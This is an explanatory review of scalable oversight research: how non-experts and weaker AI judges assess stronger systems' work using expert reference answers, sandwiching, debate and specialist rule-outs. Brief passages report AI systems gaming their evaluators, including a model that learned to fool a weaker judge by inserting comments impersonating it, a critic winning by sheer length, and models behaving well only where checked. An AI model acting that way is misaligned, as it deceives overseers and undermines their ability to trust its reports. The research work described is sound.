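# Judging expert work with an expert's answer in hand: what non-experts and weaker AI judges can and cannot do

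## The problem of judging work beyond one's own skill

People and AI systems often have to judge work they could not have produced. A patient decides whether to follow a doctor's advice, and an AI model grades a stronger model's answers. A common remedy is to give the judge an expert's answer for comparison. This helps a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and it introduces errors of its own.

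Suppose a manager with no training in accounting asks an AI system what expense to record for 2023 for telephones the company leases for its sales staff. The two-year lease starts on April 1, 2023. The company pays $3,000 at once and owes $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and another $9,000 a year after that. The system answers $3,000, because that is what the company paid in 2023. This answer sounds sensible but is wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes the lease question with a finance expert's answer. The payments total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. Since the company has paid only $3,000 of that, it must also record that it owes $4,875.

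The manager can use the expert's answer to reject the $3,000 figure without knowing the accounting rule behind it. Without that answer, the manager has no expert material for judging the figure.

### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. The term first described a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. A user might need hours to inspect the robot's work properly, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortage of skill, defining the problem as how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. More time would solve the first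 problem, because the user could find the dirt, but a few extra hours would not teach a manager how to account for a lease.

No settled method exists for judging work beyond one's own skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists proposals such as having capable systems debate each other in front of a less capable judge, but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

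This problem already arises in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that a computer program can check line by line. As Louadi (2026) points out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the program can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted to know. Four weeks later mathematicians were still disputing whether one of the ten statements had the intended meaning. The statements that humans had to read came to only 55.6 kilobytes, against 20.6 megabytes of proofs, but they contained 218 custom definitions, and only an expert can tell whether such definitions are right.

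Much of the field hopes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, an idea that alignment researcher Jan Leike called a common theme in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is true of some tasks. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, for example. But in the lease, the figure "$3,000" shows no sign of being wrong, and a judge without the expert's answer can check it only by working it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike made the related point that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate stays the same.

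Experiments with AI judges mostly support this worry. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked a range of models to pick the better of two answers and tested whether the same models could solve the questions. The better solvers were the better judges, though the models still misjudged between 14% and 37% of the questions they could solve. When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, all the judges reached about 95% accuracy, which suggests that the weaker ones had done worse because they lacked the answer.

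*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link between a model answering a question correctly and judging another model's answer to it correctly. The study controlled for whether the judged answer was right, and the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Leniency explains much of this. On average, the judges' pass rate was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct, so they scored well on correct answers whether or not they knew the subject. However, the study mostly paired strong judges with weaker systems, so its result bears less on weak judges, meaning those less able at the task than the system they assess.

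Other results are also mixed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models judged less accurately on the questions where they had failed to improve a flawed answer by themselves. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which concerns judging whether AI responses are safe, models with higher knowledge scores judged better on average, but there were many exceptions, and no single ability consistently predicted how well a model judged. Being able to do the work seems to help a judge but not to guarantee good judgment.

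People also have trouble judging work beyond their own skill. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed non-experts answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI model whose accuracy four physicians had rated. The participants found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and many were inclined to follow them. They also did no better than chance at guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, however, often, though not always, recognized inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot and trusted it less.

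### What expert material gives the judge

An exemplar is any piece of expert work that a judge receives as an aid. The judge can compare other work with it instead of solving the problem, use it to learn the scale of quality, or use it to see what good work contains. The main kinds of exemplar differ in which of these uses they suit best.

| Exemplar | What the manager would hold | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
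| Reference answer: an expert's answer to the same question | "$7,875, with $4,875 still owed" | Comparing instead of solving |
| Worked solution: a reference answer with every step | The whole calculation, from $21,000 down to $7,875 | Comparing step by step, and seeing what a full answer contains |
| Marked examples: other pieces of work with an expert's marks | Three answers about other leases, marked 2, 5 and 9 out of 10 | Learning the scale |
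| Rubric: a list of criteria to check one by one | "Spreads the total cost over the lease"; "counts nine months" | Knowing what good work contains |

A reference answer, or an answer key where only one answer is right, gives the most direct help. A judge without one has to find the correct answer and then compare it with the answer being judged. As Krumdick and colleagues explain, a judge with a reference only has to compare the two. A worked solution also lets the judge notice when someone reached the right number by a wrong method.

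Someone reading a physics essay may follow every paragraph and still not know whether it deserves 12 marks or 18. Marked examples at several levels show how an expert uses the scale, though they do not supply the answer to the question at hand. A rubric breaks quality into parts, but a more detailed rubric is not always better. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a thermodynamics exam with 252 students, in which detailed rubrics made AI grading less accurate.

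The expertise behind the reference matters, as well as the comparison itself. Lin and colleagues also had each judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will mark a correct answer wrong, and on a hard multiple-choice exam this method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

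### When comparing is enough

Comparing an answer with an expert's can make up for a judge's lack of skill if the expert's answer is right, the judge can tell whether two answers say the same thing, and good answers resemble one another, but any of these conditions can fail.

- The exemplar may be wrong. In MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, the reference answer gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.
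- The judge may not recognize a match. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system correctly named the kind of dragon that nests in a fictional mountain range, and the AI judge gave it the minimum score of 1 where a human gave 4.
- Good answers may differ. International accounting rules permit the simple treatment of the telephone lease but do not require it, so an answer that put the lease on the balance sheet could be acceptable with quite different figures.

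A judge who marks down the balance-sheet answer because it looks unfamiliar shows reference bias, which means favouring work that resembles the reference over equally good work that does not. The risk is larger in fields such as translation, where there are many good ways to translate the same sentence.

Deciding whether an answer matches the reference still takes some skill. Krumdick and colleagues employed analysts with finance degrees, gave them the reference answers, and still had to write rules for what counted as the same. A right total with wrong intermediate steps counted as incorrect, while small rounding differences did not matter. If a candidate answer left out something in the reference, the analysts had to decide whether the omission was crucial. Even with these rules, all three analysts agreed on only 54% of the items, and the researchers dropped 13% because no clear verdict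 emerged. The manager would meet the same difficulty with an answer that gave the $7,875 but never mentioned the $4,875 still owed, because deciding whether that omission matters takes accounting knowledge.

### Why use the AI if an expert has already answered?

For a single lease, the objection is correct. The manager should use the expert's figure and ignore the AI system. Expert answers are worth paying for when they are used for more than one decision. The 160 finance questions in *No Free Labels* took about an hour each to create and were then used to mark 960 answers from six AI models.

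A company can also pay for spot checks. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 leases and gets 50 wrong. If an expert redoes a random 50 of the leases, the chance of catching at least one error is better than nine in ten. If only five of the 1,000 are wrong, the chance falls below one in four, so spot checks are much better at measuring common errors than at catching rare ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes a version for training in which a system sees its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps 10%, and has to do well on all of them. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that if powerful models can learn from few examples, the best plan may be to buy far fewer expert judgments and spend much more on each.

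Another approach is to train a model on questions that experts have answered and hope that it behaves equally well on the rest. Leike presents this kind of generalization as an alternative to supervising the hard cases directly. But the model might instead learn to be careful only on questions where someone can check its answers.

Expert answers can also test the judge. Researchers withhold them while the judge works, then use them to count its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues used this logic in their "sandwiching" design, where the experts come in only at the end. But *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that tasks needing scalable oversight are by definition hard for humans to evaluate. A test therefore has to use questions that experts can still answer, and the judge's record on those is only a guide to how it will do on harder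 ones. Spot checks avoid this problem if the sample is random and the experts can answer every question in it.

### How to measure a judge

Suppose an AI judge assesses 100 candidate answers, and an expert then does the same.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 76 | 14 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 6 |

The judge passed 14 bad answers (false accepts) and failed 4 good ones (false rejects). It agrees with the expert on 82 answers out of 100, but a judge who passed every answer unread would agree on 80.

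Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes work. Here the judge passes 90% and the expert 80%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The judge who passes everything gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. This judge wrongly fails 5% of the good work and wrongly passes 70% of the bad, and the wrong passes are the greater danger to the manager.

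Current AI judges can agree closely with one another. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built on human-written puzzles, three AI judges marked the same 1,540 answers. Each pair agreed on 95% to 97% of them, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on which model had written the answers. This agreement doesn't show that the marks were correct, because the judges could share a mistake.

When work is marked on a scale, it is also necessary to measure rank-order agreement, which is whether two judges put the same pieces of work in the same order of quality. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse order produces the same average, 16, and the same spread, but the best essay gets the lowest mark. Spearman's correlation, which compares the two orderings and runs from −1 to 1, is −1 in this case. A marker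 who took four marks off every essay would score 1, even though the average error would be 4 marks, almost as large as the 4.8 for the reversed marks.

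## Weak judges without an expert answer: sandwiching and debate experiments

To know what an expert's answer adds, we need to know how well weak judges do without one. In most experiments that test this, the judges get help from AI models instead, either by questioning a model or by reading arguments for and against an answer.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether non-experts can get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts may question, prompt or retrain the model, but they may not use any expert help, including anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check the result. In one illustration, people with no medical training try to make a language model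 give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If a method like theirs keeps passing the experts' checks, that gives some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can check.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts at the end. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story, but the model had the whole text. Four people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

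| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same participants, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The participants found some sensible ways to test the model. On QuALITY, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked it separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, to see if it contradicted itself. But they were still overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

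The samples were tiny, and the researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each task for scoring too well without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which isn't allowed in strict sandwiching. Participants seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second. The questions covered so many subjects that knowing the answer to one was little help in judging the next.

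### Deferring to the model

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. They reanalysed the conversations and suggested that participants may often have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't.

Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. That person scores about 57% alone, as the participants did. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, almost exactly what the participants scored with the model. The match is partly luck, because a model probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard. Still, a gain of this size doesn't require anyone to judge the model's arguments. It would also vanish once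 the model could correctly answer every question the person could.

The conversations are weaker evidence. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the theory, but people also talk longest about the questions they find hardest. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where participants could not know the answers beforehand but could check what the model told them against the story.

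Recchia and colleagues then tested what happens when people see an AI system's answer before they research the question. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

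Participants with this list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74% correctly. GPT-4 alone got 75% right, so accepting all of its answers without reading them would have worked at least as well as spending 20 minutes on each.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This inference can be reasonable if the system is usually right, but it is only as reliable as the search. Experts reviewed the research points GPT-4 had suggested for the questions it got wrong, and judged that on average only 39% would steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

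In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted with a model about similar questions, on which the model alone scored 75%. The half who had only the chat scored 69%. The other half first read model-written arguments for both answers and scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's own score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the study, reports that the paired arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, where a judge is most needed.

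### Debate

Debate extends the idea of paired arguments. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, as opposing experts do in court, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge can reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

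Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the standard form, researchers assign the model an answer that is wrong half the time, and judges do worse than they do under debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the human judges' errors to consultants that obscured the relevant evidence. But standard consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a good model choosing its own answer is right far more than half the time. A fairer baseline is open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

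How much debate helps also depends on whether the judge lacks information or skill. In many debate experiments, the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot, so a debater can supply the missing information by quoting. Similarly, if the manager with the telephone lease has never seen the contract, a debater can quote the payment dates. But if the manager has read the contract and doesn't know that the cost must be spread over its term, the manager lacks skill, and quoting the contract won't fix that. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

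#### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to test a large gap in skill by hiring five judges who could not program. The judges saw a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. They could use a search engine. In the debates, two models each argued for a different output. In the consultancies, one model argued for an output picked at random. The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4 Turbo on easy problems, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones.

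The non-programmers judged accurately even in the consultancies, and the researchers took this as a sign that the test had failed. Debate is supposed to protect a judge from a persuasive but dishonest expert, so it has nothing to correct if a model arguing alone for a wrong answer can't fool a non-expert.

The problem was with the models. On easy questions, they argued badly for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at deception, so the researchers removed the hints. They also gave it a falsified step-by-step record of the code's execution to make its false case more concrete, but it still made obvious mistakes. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes even when arguing for the right answer. The team dropped the project in this form but did not regard it as a negative result for debate. There were too few sessions to provide strong evidence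 either way.

#### Debates with stronger models

Later experiments used more capable debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The study had 507 human judges across its conditions. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

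Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Random guessing would score 50%, so the debates did more to correct false beliefs than to make the judges reliable. When the researchers combined the judges' verdicts after the debate in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3%.

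Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' high starting scores mean they already knew most of the answers, so they were not very weak judges on these questions.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they lacked only skill. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. They compared this setup with open consultancy. In one pairing, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, and the model it judged could solve 62.5%.

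Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. The judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from fewer false accepts, which fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejects changed little. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less of the work when there was a critic. For one of these judges, reviewers found that 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in the consultancies relied on independent checking, compared with only 16% to 31% in the debates.

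Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. A critic can turn a hard question ("is this program right?") into an easier one ("does it fail on this input?"). The judge still has to be able and willing to answer the easier question. For example, a critic could correctly tell the manager that the lease cost must be spread over two years, but the manager would need some accounting knowledge to verify it.

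Further rounds of rebuttal added almost no benefit beyond that of a single critique. Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

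Debate may help more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on an answer key gave 77.3%. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers set a word limit.

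### Debate with an expert answer

Kenton and colleagues had reference answers for all their problems but withheld them from the judge. They reasoned that debate is for tasks without such answers, and that anyone who had the answers would use them directly. This may be why no debate or critique experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a weak judge both the arguments and an expert's answer.

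The combination would be worth testing. A manager who has the expert's answer to the lease question may still not know whether leaving out the $4,875 matters, and a critic could explain why it does. It is unknown whether that explanation would help or mislead the judge.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test. It presents five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with experts checking the work and describing the errors. The descriptions matter because a judge can reject flawed work for the wrong reason, and researchers who had only pass-or-fail labels would count that as a success.

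One dataset has 191 graduate-level science questions. For each, specialists approved or rewrote a correct solution and a deceptive one. They tried to make the errors in the deceptive solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. GPT-4o was about as good as the other leading models at telling whether these solutions were flawed, but much worse at identifying the first error.

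The researchers also gave a model the correct and the flawed solution side by side, labelled as such, and asked it to find the first error. Its answer agreed with the expert's on 73.8% of the science questions and on 92.6% of 95 problems from a second dataset, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Models that saw only the flawed solution missed some errors that this one found, so a correct worked solution seems to help in locating a mistake. However, the model also knew from the labels which solution was flawed, and a real judge wouldn't know that.

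*FindTheFlaws* also shows how hard it can be to get a trustworthy expert answer. It includes 319 medical exam questions, most of which the researchers chose because GPT-4 got them wrong. Two clinicians answered each one, typically taking about half an hour. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or the mismatch may have come from differences between British and American practice. The researchers left these questions out of their results.

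### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each say something useful about it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

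Each option in a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives the full answer, and a no rules out one option. Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it picked the option the specialist ruled out. It therefore picks the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions where the specialist says no.

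We can also work backwards to estimate the system's accuracy. If K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, the estimate is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). Here that gives the correct accuracy, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, without anyone needing to know the right answer to any of the questions.

But researchers need many more rule-outs than full answers to reach the same precision. They need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the system's true accuracy. That is 3.9 rule-outs for each full answer in this example, and 71 with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

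The experiments show the same pattern. When a model sorted medical abstracts into a few disease categories, its estimated accuracy was 68.8% from rule-outs alone, close to the 70.4% from full answers. When it sorted a small set of Japanese company reports into 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% from rule-outs and 19.4% from full answers, and the rule-out estimate was very unstable. Combining rule-outs with full answers generally gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

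Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the results show that the statistics work, but not how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. The method is also much better at grading a system than at checking a particular answer. In the example, the system gets 30% of questions wrong, and a single specialist's rule-out exposes only a third of those errors. About 78% of the remaining answers are right (70 out of every 90), and the judge cannot tell which ones are wrong.

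A judge with no specialist to consult might still be able to work out which of two people knows more. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give the example of a circle of radius 1 rolling around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times. Someone who knows this can predict that the other person will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that the other will say four. A layperson could therefore trust whichever person better predicts the other's answer. The simplest form of the method relies on both people answering honestly, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion between AI systems as a problem they have not solved.

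## Finance and mathematics answers checked against an expert's key

If an expert's answer makes up for missing knowledge, it should help most on the questions a judge cannot answer alone. Krumdick and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels*, the source of the telephone lease example, by having AI judges grade the same answers with and without a human-written key. They knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

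### How the study worked

Besides the 160 finance questions, the researchers used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, producing 1,200 answers. Three people with access to the key then marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The finance questions were hard for these models. GPT-4o did best with 68% correct, and the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, got 35%.

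The other five models also served as judges. In one task, the judge marked a single answer as correct or incorrect. In the other, it chose between an answer that the human markers had passed and one that they had failed. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed. Judges did both tasks with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written key.

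GPT-4o was the strongest of the six models, but the study is still relevant to weak judges because it reports separately on the questions each judge got wrong.

### Questions the judge could and could not answer

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human markers when the judge chose between two answers. The figures come from the study's April 2026 revision and differ slightly from those in the first version.

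| Judge | Question judge got right: no reference | Own answer | Human key | Question judge got wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
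| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o agreed poorly with the human markers on questions it had got wrong, but agreed well when it was given a key. The key helped much less on questions it had got right. The other judges show a similar pattern, though Yi judged poorly without a key even on questions it had answered correctly.

The judges did worse on the questions they got wrong, and most of the difference seems to come from not having the right answer rather than from those questions being harder to grade. With the human key, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on them, not far below its 0.92 on the others.

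Lin and colleagues found a much weaker link between answering and judging, but the two results are compatible. Their judges also scored far better on questions they could answer. On a hard multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest. (F1 combines the share of passed answers that deserved to pass with the share of good answers that passed.) However, other models can often answer the same questions, so these lenient judges would score well on them anyway. Leniency can't help a judge who must choose between one right answer and one wrong one, and Krumdick and colleagues still found a large gap in that task.

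### Why a judge's own answer can make things worse

GPT-4o did worse with its own wrong answers as references (0.16) than with no reference (0.30). This could be because a judge tends to choose the answer that matches its reference. Suppose an AI judge believes that a lease expense is $3,000 and must choose between answers of $3,000 and $7,875. With its own answer as the reference, it will probably choose $3,000 because the figures match. With no reference, it may still notice that the $7,875 answer spreads the cost over the lease and find that convincing.

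Using the judge's own answer as the reference helps when that answer is right, because judges can be misled by the answer they are grading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 misjudged elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. In a small test with 10 mathematics questions, each judged in two orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate conversation and was then shown that solution, it failed in 3 cases.

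Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in later models. Even on exam questions that they had answered correctly, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 reached an F1 score of only about 60% when the answer they were judging was wrong. A key can therefore supply an answer that the judge lacks, and it can also keep a judge that can answer the question correctly from being misled by a wrong answer.

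In the single-answer task, the judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was largest when they had no reference or used one they had written. The human key reduced the gap and both kinds of error overall.

### A small judge with a key against a large one without

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a small model with a human-written key can judge better than a large model without one. In their example, the small model is Qwen 2.5 7B, which can run on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, and the large model is GPT-4o.

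Qwen with the human key also did better than GPT-4o when marking one answer at a time. Its kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own answers and 0.47 for GPT-4o with no reference. Rewording the instructions barely changed the result.

It does not clearly hold when the judge chooses between two answers. In that test, Qwen with the key had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own answers. GPT-4o with the human key scored 0.95, so it is better to use the key with the larger model when both are available.

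Which judge does better depends on how many of the questions the large model can answer. When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, it scored 0.94 on questions it had got right and 0.54 on those it had got wrong. If we treat these scores as simple averages, GPT-4o would need to know the answer to about 78% of the questions to match Qwen's 0.85. This estimate is rough, partly because Qwen would also do somewhat worse on a harder set, but it shows why the expert's key becomes more useful as questions get harder for the large model.

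The single-answer result is more relevant to the manager with the lease, who has one figure to accept or reject and no guarantee that a correct alternative is available.

### What makes a reference useful

The human keys might have helped for some reason other than being correct. Judges may grade more carefully whenever they have something to compare with, or the analysts' style of explanation may have helped. To test this, the researchers tried other references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The table shows the results across all five judges.

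| Reference | Kappa with the human markers |
| --- | --- |
| Human-written key | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's own correct answer | 0.61 |
| Key to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| No reference | 0.46 |
| Human-written key edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated key made little difference, so having something to compare with is not enough. GPT-4o's correct answers worked nearly as well as the human ones, which suggests that a key's correctness matters much more than who wrote it. Correct answers also helped on questions the judges could not answer themselves, where kappa was 0.52 with GPT-4o's answer, 0.57 with the human key and 0.22 with no key.

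Krumdick and colleagues conclude that experts can check model-written keys instead of writing their own, which could save a lot of time. But the people who approved GPT-4o's answers already had the human-written key, so the study doesn't show how well or how quickly experts would check a model's answer without one. This method also can't supply a key for questions that every available model gets wrong, which are the ones where a judge most needs help.

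The edited keys kept the style of the originals but changed the final answer. They mostly caused false rejects, because correct answers no longer matched. A judge who trusted these keys completely would have failed nearly every answer, giving a kappa of about 0. The judges scored 0.21, but mostly by accident, because they often claimed that an answer agreed with the key when it did not. In one case, the key confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed a correct answer anyway. The researchers saw this several times with GPT-4o and never with the other judges.

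### Errors in the MT-Bench references

Wrong keys also occur by accident. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark created by Zheng and colleagues. The chatbot company Inflection AI was the first to report a serious problem, in *Inflection-2.5* (2024), which states that nearly 25% of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had an incorrect reference or a question with a flawed premise. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found faults in 15 of the references. Some had the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

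The triangle described earlier, with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), shows how small the cause of an error can be. Its area is half the absolute value of 0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1). The sum is −3 − 3 = −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and got 3 − 3 = 0. It then wrote that the three points lie on a straight line and so don't form a triangle.

A judge who trusted this key would fail every model that gave the correct area. Someone with no training could catch the mistake by drawing the points on graph paper. Finance questions are much harder to check this way, and a wrong key may look as reasonable as a right one.

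Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the faulty references before running their experiment. Inflection AI also released a corrected version and reported that its own model's results on it were closer to what the company expected from other tests.

### Comparing still takes skill

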